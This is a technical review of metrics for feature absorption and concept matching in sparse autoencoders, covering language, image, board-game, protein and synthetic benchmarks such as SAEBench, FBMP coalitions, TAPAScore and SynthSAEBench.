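The high scores in the table must therefore come from messier cases. A latent might cover a member only in some contexts, or supply part of the family's direction while the main latent still fires. The search for main latents might also stop before it reaches every member's latent.

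The mean score isn't directly comparable with SAEBench's either. Dalili and Mahdavi count up to three substitutes, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, and require a combined share of at least 40%. For their full score, the cosine threshold is only 0.025, which about a quarter of random directions would meet in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations. At an L0 of 60, TopK SAEs have a full absorption score of 22.0% on letters but a mean score of only 11.6%. Under SAEBench's published fractional rule, the mean could not be lower than the full rate. The difference implies that the absorbing latent had a cosine below 0.1 on at least a tenth of the tokens.

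The trend with L0 also differs from the one in Gemma. As L0 rises from 60 to 240, the mean absorption of BatchTopK SAEs rises from 9.1% to 32.4% on letters and from 48.8% to 65.9% on families. Incidental contributions from unrelated latents could raise the mean, but full absorption on letters also rises, from 14.8% to 28.1%. The model, the SAEs and the thresholds all differ from those in the earlier studies, so the cause is unclear.

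### When a narrower latent lies outside a broader one

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* also tests word lists, such as weekdays and months, against broader groups, such as time. For each concept, it takes the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. If latents followed the human hierarchy, every token that activates the weekday latent would also activate the time latent. This pattern failed to hold in 60% of the pairs, compared with 13% when random subsets of the broader group replaced the word lists.

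Not all of these pairs show absorption. Depending on the kind of concept, the broader concept's latent still fired on the narrower concept's tokens in 78% to 98% of cases. Most of the distortion came from the narrower concept's latent, which also fired on unrelated tokens. For example, the smallest latent for the prefix "tw" was often the one for W, which also fires on many tokens whose second letter is W. A test of whether one latent's tokens include all of another's can therefore fail even when the broader concept's latent misses none of the narrower concept's tokens.

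### A preregistered score that failed

Zhang and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a child has no latent of its own. In their model, the parent's latent replaces those of k active children when λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1). With k = 2 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the parent's latent therefore gives a lower loss (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1) than two child latents (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

In synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, a direct comparison of costs put the switch within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. This mostly checks the algebra. Training TopK SAEs on such data is a better test, and these SAEs switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings.

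Zhang and colleagues tested a real model, Pythia-160m, using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. They preregistered a score for 50 families with 4 to 10 children each. They gave the model one child at a time, recorded the latent that fired most strongly, and calculated the share of a family's examples that had the same top latent. Families with a lower estimated threshold should share a latent more often, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between the threshold and this share. The preregistered criterion was a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41.

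Family size caused the wrong sign. If every child in a family has a different top latent, the most common one still accounts for a quarter of the examples in a family of four and a tenth in a family of ten. The score therefore has a baseline of 1/K, where K is the number of children. The estimated threshold, α²K/(K − 1), also falls as K grows, so the two quantities can correlate positively even if no latent represents a family.

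Controlling for family size lowered the correlation to +0.14, and subtracting the baseline brought it close to zero. The confound explains the wrong sign, but removing it didn't produce the predicted negative correlation. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the score or the theory was at fault. A replication on the larger Pythia-410m also failed, with a correlation of +0.49. They explain that result inconsistently, writing both that controlling for family size changes the correlation by at most 0.05 and that it eliminates the signal.

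A more basic problem with the test was that each example contained one child, and the theory has no threshold when k = 1. Using family size in place of the number of active children made the formula computable, but it also meant the test couldn't confirm or refute the theory.

### The decoder gap that replaced it

After this failure, Zhang and colleagues developed a score for whole families. They derived a direction for the parent and one for each child from the model's activations, and measured how similar each was to the SAE's decoder directions. The decoder gap is the parent's score minus the average of the children's scores. A large gap means that the SAE represents the family better than its members. They correlated the gap with the estimated threshold while controlling for family size, then fixed the procedure and applied it to new families:

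| | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Families used to develop the score | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Holdout families | −0.605 | −0.914 |
| Number of holdout families | 75 | 41 |

They also replaced the true children with children from other families and repeated the calculation 500 times. None of the randomised groups matched the holdout correlations, which gives a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 draws. The decoder gap therefore depends on real families, and the ordering isn't limited to the families used to develop it.

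The holdout gives less protection against choices made on the same model and SAEs. The layer 6 score uses the average direction of the family, while the layer 11 score uses the first principal component, the direction in which the family's activations vary most. When Zhang and colleagues used the average at layer 11 too, the result was within the range of the randomised groups (p = 0.108). The signal was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. Filtering removed 39 of the original 80 holdout families at layer 11. The randomised groups didn't match the real ones on word frequency, decoder norm, depth in WordNet and spelling all at once. Nobody has yet run the fixed procedure on a second model.

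It is also hard to say how much the correlation supports the theory. With family size held constant, the estimated threshold varies only with α², which measures how far the children are from their shared direction. The result therefore means the SAE favours the family over its members when the members have similar activations. The theory predicts this, but it might happen for simpler reasons, since both α² and the decoder gap come from the activations of the same words. A more direct test would be to train SAEs with different sparsity penalties and check whether each family switches at its own threshold.

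Adding the parent's direction to the activations raised the model's preference for the parent category, but adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, so this intervention didn't separate parents from children either.

### Three notions of absorption

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers have measured under the name of absorption. The last two columns apply them to a family of fruits in which "pear" is the exception:

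| Notion | Question | "Pear" latent has absorbed "fruit" | "Pear" has no latent of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does the SAE represent the parent but not the child? | No | Yes |
| Firing on each example | Does the child's latent fire when the child is present? | Yes | No |
| Subset skipping | Does the parent's latent miss some of the parent's examples? | Yes | No |

The decoder gap is a structural measure, while the preregistered score measured firing. The ablation and projection scores measure subset skipping, so an SAE could get a perfect absorption score on fruit because it has no latents for individual fruits. Anyone who claims that a new design "reduces absorption" needs to specify which notion of absorption they mean, and a low rate of subset skipping is reassuring only if the SAE still has latents for the child concepts.

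The paper's table uses a looser version of the structural notion, which requires only that the SAE have a latent aligned with the parent. Both columns would meet this requirement, and so would an SAE with perfect latents for the parent and every child. Zhang and colleagues also attribute subset skipping to hedging under a penalty on the sum of activations, but in the two-feature model full absorption lowers an L0 penalty as well.

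### Hierarchies found without labels

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* tests image SAEs without using labels to choose parents and children. For most designs, it pairs latents by how often one fires when the other does. Like activation coverage, this method excludes a real parent-child pair when absorption is complete. One of the six designs rarely activates similar latents together, and it produced no hierarchy on activations from the image model CLIP.

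For the remaining pairs, the paper tests for soft absorption with two measures. Activation dominance is how often the parent's latent fires at least as strongly as the child's when both fire. Conditional correlation measures whether the parent's activation rises with that of its most active child. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored low on both, and the paper concludes that strong child activations suppress the parent's.

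Low dominance can have causes other than absorption. In the two-feature model, any δ above zero makes the child's latent fire more strongly than the parent's, so dominance detects partial absorption. But dominance will also be low without absorption if the model represents the child more strongly than the parent. The paper's example is that a model can be more confident that something is an egg than that it came from a chicken. Conditional correlation doesn't depend on the features' relative strengths, but it will be low if they vary independently. The paper checks its measures of the hierarchy's structure against the ImageNet hierarchy of image classes, but it doesn't check these two scores that way.

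## Matching one image concept to several latents

Image models allow tests on concepts unrelated to spelling, because people have labelled large collections of photographs with what they show. Klotz and colleagues match each labelled concept both to its best single latent in an image SAE and to a small group of latents, which they call a coalition. A coalition might undo absorption's effect on the score, because an example of the concept could count as found when either the parent's latent or the child's latent fires.

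### Birds, everyday scenes and two image models

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the final-layer output of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Each image gives one activation vector. The labels come from CUB-200-2011, which annotates bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast, and MS-COCO, which marks 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

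They compared TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. All except the JumpReLU SAEs used 32 active latents per image, about the number of attributes in a typical bird photograph. At the two smallest widths, 128 and 256, there are fewer latents than bird attributes, so many attributes can't have a latent of their own.

For one-to-one matching, Klotz and colleagues take the latent with the highest F1 for each concept and average these scores over all concepts. The same latent can match several concepts. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, so it gets more good matches by luck. To correct for this, they subtract the score an untrained SAE of the same size gets with the same matching method.

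### Building a coalition

Their method for coalitions is called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). As in one-to-one matching, a latent counts as firing on an image whenever its activation is above zero. For each concept, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty coalition and a list of all the images that have the label.
2. Find the latent that best matches the images still on the list.
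3. Check whether adding this latent would raise the coalition's F1 on the full set of labels. The coalition counts as "on" when any of its latents fires. If F1 wouldn't rise, stop without adding the latent.
4. Otherwise, add the latent and remove the images on which it fires from the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the coalition reaches its maximum size, which is normally three.

Step 2 uses a generalisation of F1,

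F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1, and a smaller β gives precision more weight. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, because a latent in a coalition doesn't need high recall on its own.

Coalitions outscored single latents for all four SAE designs, both datasets and both image models. This is partly guaranteed when β = 1, because the algorithm then starts with the one-to-one match and adds other latents only if they raise F1. The score before subtracting the untrained baseline therefore can't fall. Subtracting the baseline makes the comparison more informative, since coalitions in an untrained SAE have the same advantage.

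Klotz and colleagues show the size of this gain only in plots. The figures they give compare FBMP with a naive coalition of the ten latents that have the highest individual F1. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, with the untrained baseline subtracted, the scores are:

| Latents in the SAE | Naive coalition of ten | FBMP, up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

These differences exaggerate the benefit of using several latents. The naive method with one latent is the same as one-to-one matching, and its score falls steadily as it adds more latents. The gain over a single latent must therefore be smaller than 0.26 and 0.24.

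On the bird photographs, as JumpReLU SAEs on CLIP got wider, the coalition score rose but the one-to-one score slowly fell. We would expect this widening gap if absorption increased with width, as it does in language models, but ordinary feature splitting would also widen the gap.

### Repairing an absorbed parent

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a dog. The dog latent fires on 70 of these and on five photographs without dogs. It is silent on all 20 photographs of poodles, and a poodle latent fires on exactly those. A third latent responds to leashes. Here is how FBMP could build the coalition:

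| Latent added | New photographs with a dog | New photographs without | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 70 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Poodle | 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Leash | 6 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The dog latent loses recall because of the poodles, as in the single-latent calculations for the two-feature model. The second row shows that adding the poodle latent restores it. FBMP does this without a label for poodles. It also avoids redundant choices. A latent for dog faces that fires on 60 of the first 70 photographs would have a much higher F1 on its own than the poodle latent, but those photographs are no longer on the list after the first step.

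Klotz and colleagues did not measure absorption. They mention it in their introduction as one way SAEs fail, but they designed coalitions mainly to deal with splitting. One can infer from how the method works that a coalition can repair an absorbed parent, but nobody has shown that this explains the method's gain on real images.

How well the repair works also depends on the number of children. If forty equally common children together account for a fifth of the parent's examples, adding two child latents to the parent's latent raises recall only from 0.80 to 0.81. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute for a TopK SAE on the bird photographs, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They take a coalition of more than ten latents as a sign that the SAE has not properly learned the attribute. Under absorption, it could also mean that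 the SAE has learned the attribute but with many exceptions.

### What the coalition score can't distinguish

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formally models splitting and absorption, showing why the coalition score can't distinguish them. In the splitting model, the latents that divide up the parent's examples all share its decoder direction, while in the absorption model the absorbing latent has a different one. The firing patterns can still be identical, with one latent firing on all dogs except poodles and another on poodles. FBMP uses only these patterns, so it would build the same coalition with the same score in both cases. Comparing decoder directions could help, although the latents in a real split don't have exactly the same direction either.

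The leash latent is a different problem, because it doesn't represent dogs. It is added to the coalition because the condition for adding a latent is weak. A new latent raises F1 whenever the share of its new firings that are correct exceeds half the current F1. For the leash latent this share is 0.60, and the threshold was only 0.46. If the current F1 is 0.40, a latent can be added even if almost 80% of its new firings are wrong. The condition is therefore weakest for the concepts that the SAE represents worst. Subtracting the untrained baseline corrects for chance matches on average, but it doesn't correct for the leash latent's matches, because leashes really do occur with dogs.

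Labelling mistakes can have a similar effect. Some birds in CUB are labelled with the wrong breast pattern. If an image has a label it shouldn't have, a latent that correctly stays inactive on it loses recall, and FBMP may add another latent to cover the mislabelled image.

A coalition can only add firings, so it can't fix a latent that is too broad for the label. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the coalition lacked the label because the orange was on the underside of the bird. The SAE seems to have represented the colour without its location, much as it might represent a parent concept but have no separate latent for the child. Similarly, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* describes a CLIP latent for "pool" that covers both swimming pools and billiards. Any coalition for billiards that includes this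 latent will also fire on swimming pools.

FBMP can't combine two latents into a narrower concept either. In Klotz and colleagues' example, an SAE might represent a striped belly with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A coalition of these two would also fire on plain bellies and striped wings. Detecting a striped belly requires both latents to fire, which a k-sparse probe could check by adding their activations and setting a high enough cutoff. The paper's formula for the matching score combines latents with "and", but this appears to be an error, since the algorithm and the later perturbation test both use "or". With "and", a coalition of a fully absorbed parent's latent and the child's would never fire, because the two latents never fire together.

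Even when the repair works, the score applies to the coalition as a whole, and no single latent in it tracks the concept. In the example, the coalition of dog and poodle latents has an F1 of 0.92, but someone who watches only the dog latent will still miss every poodle. Watching both latents would solve this, but finding the poodle latent required labels for dogs, and the coalition could still miss a breed that was absent from the labelled photographs. Reporting the one-to-one score and the coalition's size alongside its F1 would at least show how much the result depends on combining latents.

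The same datasets would allow a direct test for absorption. A researcher could combine the COCO labels for dogs, horses, giraffes and other animals into one "animal" label, find the single latent that best matches it, and measure that latent's recall on each kind of animal. If it rarely fired on giraffes and a giraffe latent fired instead, that would be good evidence of absorption. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) comes close to this test by scoring how fully single DINOv2 latents cover a broader category. For example, one latent in layer 36 fires on both orcas and grey whales. A low coverage score would show that a latent misses part of the category, but not whether another latent fires on that part instead.

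### Editing one attribute at a time

A group of latents can match a label because the latents respond to something that merely appears alongside the concept. Klotz and colleagues test for this with the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore). They use an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, then check whether the activations of the matched latents change with it.

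A coalition's response is 1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average response of the coalitions for the attributes that the edits add, and Δ_rem is the average for those they remove. The bird edits replace one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, so a perfect score is 2. The edits to scenes only remove objects, because adding them often looked unrealistic, so there a perfect score is 1.

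The final sets contain 2,933 pairs of bird images covering 43 attributes and 2,534 pairs of scenes covering 79 kinds of object. People checked every scene pair but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. Klotz and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs are faulty.

In the dog example, the test would reward the poodle latent and expose the leash latent. Suppose that we edit the dog out of all 100 dog photographs but leave any leashes in place, and that the leash latent also fires on 20 of the photographs that the other two latents already cover:

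| Coalition | F1 | TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Dog, poodle | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Dog, poodle, leash | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The dog latent alone can't switch off when a poodle is removed, because it was already off. Adding the leash latent raises F1, but the coalition stays on in the 26 photographs where a leash remains, so it switches off in only 70 of the 96 where it was on before.

The real results show the same kind of divergence. TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, so it does measure something that SAEs learn. But a better match didn't always bring a better response to edits. Klotz and colleagues again give the scores only as plots, which show these trends for coalitions in SAEs trained on CLIP:

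| SAE design | TAPAScore on birds as width grows | TAPAScore on scenes as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then falls |
| BatchTopK | Follows the matching score | Rises, then falls |
| Matryoshka | Follows the matching score | Rises up to 2,048 latents, but is lower overall |
| JumpReLU | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 latents |

For TopK SAEs on birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents while TAPAScore fell. Across all SAEs, the two scores correlated positively on birds, but on scenes the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for one-to-one matches. The declines at large widths were milder with DINOv2.

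Absorption alone is unlikely to explain these declines. If wider SAEs had more absorbed children than three latents could cover, the coalitions would miss more labelled images and the matching score should fall too. Latents for things that merely occur with the concept would explain both trends. The best single latent for "sports ball" in a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents is an example. The four images that activate it most are all about tennis, but only one has the label. Such a latent would probably keep firing after an edit removed the ball.

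Klotz and colleagues also found that the coalitions for unedited attributes changed state 12% of the time on scenes and 21% on birds. They consider this low enough to rule out unselective responses as the reason for high TAPAScores. But 21% isn't negligible for attributes that were supposed to stay the same, though some of the changes may come from faulty edits. The figures combine changes in both directions, so they don't show whether editing an image tends to switch latents off in general, which would inflate the score for removals.

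Like activation overlap, TAPAScore misses partial absorption because it doesn't account for how strongly latents fire. Klotz and colleagues tried a matching method that uses activation strengths, and it gave lower TAPAScores than FBMP at almost every width. This result supports their choice of FBMP for finding matches, but it doesn't measure how often a child weakens its parent's latent.

### Board games

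An earlier score for game-playing models also combines latents with "or", but its condition for including them is stricter. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The rules of each game determine the position after every move, so the labels are exact. Chess has 768 labels, one for each type of piece on each square, and Othello has 128.

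Their coverage score is the average F1 of the best single latent for each label. Their reconstruction score uses every latent that predicts a label with at least 0.95 precision on 1,000 games. It counts a piece as present if any of these latents fires, and tests the result on 1,000 other games.

| Score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
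| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs evidently contain most of the information about the board, although single latents match the labels poorly. The untrained models also score lower on reconstruction than on coverage, so combining latents doesn't have to reward noise if the precision requirement is strict and the test uses new games. But combining latents doesn't explain the whole rise from 0.48 to 0.85, because coverage gives every label equal weight, while reconstruction averages over whole boards, where common placements count for more. The best coverage and the best reconstruction may also come from different SAEs.

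The study required high precision because some latents respond to common arrangements of several pieces. A latent for an arrangement that includes a knight on f3 is a child of the concept "knight on f3" and could absorb it. The reconstruction score would then hide the absorption by counting both latents. Coverage should reveal it, but *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no clear advantage on either score for Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption than most designs on first letters in SAEBench. Absorption may therefore not be the main reason for the low coverage in chess. The reconstruction score can still separate designs in other settings. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across eight types of SAE on an Othello model, at similar values of L0.

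### Proteins

Research on proteins has dealt with low recall by grouping examples instead of latents. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared SAE latents from ESM-2, a protein language model, with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database. Many of these concepts cover a whole domain, a section of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long. One latent fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. It has perfect precision, but its recall over amino acids is 0.011.

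Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision over amino acids but recall over domains. They count a domain as found if the latent fires anywhere inside it. This raises the latent's recall to 1.0 and its F1 from 0.02 to 1.0. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same approach. The approach makes sense for finding domains, but a latent with a perfect score may not mark where a domain begins and ends.

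Measuring recall over domains hides some kinds of absorption but not others. If another latent fires instead of the main one at certain positions in every domain, recall stays at 1.0 because the main latent still fires elsewhere in each domain. If the main latent does not fire at all in 9 of 45 domains, perhaps because they belong to a subfamily with its own latent, recall falls to 0.80. Matching the concept to a coalition of latents could hide that drop as well.

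One group of latents in *InterPLM* suggests that a parent concept's latent can keep firing on a child concept's examples even when the child has its own latent. Three latents match the label for TonB-dependent receptor beta barrels, a specific kind of barrel-shaped protein structure. One fires almost only on these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels more generally, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou report that these two have high recall on the receptors but low precision, which lowers their F1. If absorption were complete, they would not fire on the receptors. They could still fire more weakly on the receptors than on other barrels, which these scores wouldn't show.

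Protein databases are also incomplete. *RumiFold* (2026) matched latents from a protein-folding model to Swiss-Prot and counted every missing annotation as a negative, so its label scores are lower bounds. When a latent fires correctly on an unlabelled example, the missing label lowers its measured precision. Missing labels could also stop FBMP from adding a child's latent if too many of the child's examples are unlabelled, but they don't by themselves create the low recall that absorption causes.

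## Which scores track the truth on synthetic features

Every test on a real model depends on labels, and a label may not correspond to anything the model represents. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the features, decides when each one fires, and adds up their directions to produce activations. We can then compare an SAE's latents with the features themselves. The toy experiments on absorption used this method, but with at most 12 features.

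### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled the approach up to 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. In their standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, each activation vector is

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength on that input (zero if it doesn't fire), and b is a constant offset. An average of 34 features fire at once. With so many features in so few dimensions, their directions overlap, and the closest other direction to a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

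Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one of four siblings can fire at a time. The other 5,504 features are outside the trees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for real models to have fewer latents than the model has features. The features fill the trees level by level in order of frequency, so the 4,096 most frequent are the 128 roots, all 512 children, all 2,048 grandchildren and 1,408 of the great-grandchildren. If an SAE learned exactly these, all but 128 of its latents would represent a child of another feature, so absorption could occur almost anywhere. The reverse case could also occur, because 1,696 of the grandchildren would have a latent while none of their children did.

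Two details of the design should encourage absorption. First, a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's, so one latent can write both in a nearly fixed ratio. Absorption was only partial in the toy experiment where the parent's strength varied independently. Second, parents rarely fire alone. The published formulas raise each child's chance of firing to compensate for the exclusions among siblings, so for most parents, at least one of the four children is almost certain to fire too. By a rough calculation from these formulas, a root fires without any of its children about 11% of the time, and a feature one level down does so less than 0.1% of the time. The same calculation gives an average of 34 active features, which agrees with the published figure. In the two-feature model, by contrast, the parent was alone on 80% of its examples. An SAE here would hardly need a latent for the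 parent, because the four children's latents could write the parent's direction.

### What the two truth measures register

SynthSAEBench has two main measures of how well an SAE has learned the features. Later work calls them GT-MCC and GT-F1, where GT stands for "ground truth".

GT-MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, averages cosines rather than correlations. It pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the total absolute cosine between decoder directions and feature directions, then averages the absolute cosines over the pairs.

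GT-F1 matches each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction, then calculates the F1 between the inputs on which the latent fires and those on which the feature fires. Any activation above zero counts as firing. The score is the average over latents, and several latents can match the same feature.

We can calculate both for the two-feature model, again with a child that accounts for a fifth of the parent's examples:

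| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.78 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-MCC | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GT-F1, child's latent matched with the child | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GT-F1, child's latent matched with the parent | | | 0.61 |

GT-MCC falls steadily as absorption increases, even when absorption is partial. The whole drop comes from the child's latent, because the parent's latent keeps its perfect decoder cosine. GT-F1 penalises the parent's latent, but only once that latent stops firing entirely on some inputs.

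At δ = 1, the child's decoder direction is equally close to both features, so a tiny difference decides which one GT-F1 picks. If it picks the parent, the child's latent is scored against the parent, where its recall is only 0.20, and GT-F1 drops to 0.61 although the latent detects the child perfectly. In SynthSAEBench, the more frequent features are on average slightly stronger, which could lead GT-F1 to match many fully absorbing latents to the parent. A low GT-F1 might then be due more to how latents are matched to features than to when they fire.

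Both measures also average over latents rather than features. If four children absorb a parent so completely that the SAE reuses the parent's latent for something else, neither measure counts the parent as missing. The children's latents would still lower GT-MCC, because each would have a cosine of about 0.71 with its own feature. Both averages also omit any child without its own latent, and for an SAE of this width they must omit at least 12,288 features.

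Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite absorption as a reason for including the trees, but they don't report an absorption score or any other measure that isolates it. In one variation they used deeper trees with two children per feature, and the ranking of SAE designs stayed broadly the same. Training SAEs on the same features without any trees would show how much of the error comes from hierarchy. Since it is known when each feature fires, one could also measure the recall of each parent's latent separately on each child's examples, which would detect full absorption directly.

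### How far the SAEs fall short

The best GT-F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Logistic regression on the activations themselves reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. All the synthetic features are linear directions, so the gap can't be due to features that aren't, as it could be on a real model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best of 499 cutoffs for each probe, while a latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. They also averaged the probes' scores over features and the SAEs' scores over latents, so the two averages cover different sets of features.

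The gap could also have causes other than absorption. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it did for the first-letter latents, and absorption can't explain the loss of precision. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, GT-MCC rose but GT-F1 fell for every SAE design. GT-F1 probably fell because weak firings are hard to distinguish from the overlap between directions, which would be true even without any hierarchy.

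### Sparse probing against known features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k to audit the scores in SAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. He then checked whether SAEs with higher benchmark scores also had higher GT-MCC or GT-F1. For comparison, he added three deliberately damaged SAEs and an oracle that uses the 4,096 most frequent features as its decoder directions and their true strengths as its activations.

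For k-sparse probing, he made 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some ask whether a single feature is firing. Others combine two or three features with "and" or "or", to imitate labels such as "is the letter L" that may not match a single feature. Chanin calls the 4,096 most frequent features "in-sae", on the assumption that the SAEs learn roughly these. Tasks about the remaining features serve as negative controls, on which a good SAE shouldn't have an advantage. The table gives rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs:

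| Task | GT-MCC, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | GT-F1, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequent feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Combination of frequent features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Frequent and rare features combined | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
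| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

Chanin concludes that sparse probing is reasonably well calibrated, because it tracks GT-MCC and he requires a score to track only one of the two measures. That standard is lenient for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, since GT-F1 is the measure that concerns firing. On single features, the correlation with GT-F1 is moderate at best and disappears at k = 16. (With 35 SAEs, −0.22 is not clearly different from zero.)

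The best k also depends on the task. For combinations of features, the correlation with GT-MCC is highest at k = 16, which makes sense because the probe needs several latents. For single features, it is highest at k = 4 and lowest at k = 16, where the extra latents can make up for a poor main latent.

### Latents that fire too often

Probing scores track GT-MCC more closely than they track GT-F1, even though probing uses only the latents' activations and GT-MCC uses only decoder directions. Chanin's explanation is that neither probing nor GT-MCC penalises a latent for firing too often. Suppose a latent fires at about 5 on the 100 inputs with its feature and at about 0.5 on 100 inputs without it. If any activation above zero counts as firing, its precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. A probe can still classify every input correctly with a cutoff of 2, and the decoder direction is unaffected.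 GT-F1 fell as L0 rose for four of the five designs, but GT-MCC levelled off or rose slightly.

The correlation with GT-MCC must therefore arise because SAEs with better decoders usually have better encoders too. Chanin confirmed on a real Gemma Scope SAE that probing doesn't depend on the decoder. When he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857. Since absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, a good correlation across 35 SAEs doesn't guarantee that probing and GT-MCC will agree about an absorbed parent.

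### Near-perfect accuracy with imperfect directions

At k = 16, probe accuracy on single frequent features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can score well despite a lower GT-MCC partly because it learns a cutoff, and partly because it can combine latents when no single latent represents the feature. If the four children absorb a root, a probe can recover the root from at most five latents. If the 16 grandchildren absorb it instead, k = 16 is enough to include all of them.

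Absorption could also produce GT-MCC values in this range. A latent that writes its own feature and its parent equally has a cosine of 0.71 with its own feature, and one that writes its own feature and two ancestors equally has a cosine of 0.58. But in an SAE with a quarter as many latents as features, hedging would also mix directions, so values in this range aren't by themselves evidence of absorption.

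The tests are also easy because they contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, although most features are rare. Suppose a great-grandchild has no latent of its own and its parent fires on roughly 0.3% of inputs. If the negatives are a random sample, the parent's latent separates positives from negatives with an accuracy of about 0.999, because very few of the negatives contain a sibling. The same latent's precision for the great-grandchild on ordinary inputs would be only about a quarter. Chanin's negative controls test whether accuracy on rare features correlates with SAE quality, but not whether that accuracy is misleadingly high.

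The controls also behaved differently on other synthetic data. When features fired 1.5 times as often, the correlation between GT-MCC and accuracy on single rare features rose from 0.23 to 0.73, including the damaged SAEs and the oracle. Chanin suggests that the probe can then detect a rare feature through latents for related ones.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

SAEBench's original probing evaluation uses five datasets. After publication, its developers added sae-probes, a variant that uses 113 datasets and is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The tasks include predicting an athlete's sport, whether a headline made the front page, and whether one sentence entails another.

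Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs make better classifiers and found that, on the whole, they don't. For each task, they trained a k-sparse probe on activations at the last token of each text, choosing latents by difference in mean activation. When they used each task's validation data to choose between SAE probes and ordinary methods, the SAE probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered average performance.

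Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable score in the audit. He ran each evaluation five times on the same 65k Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed:

| Evaluation | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
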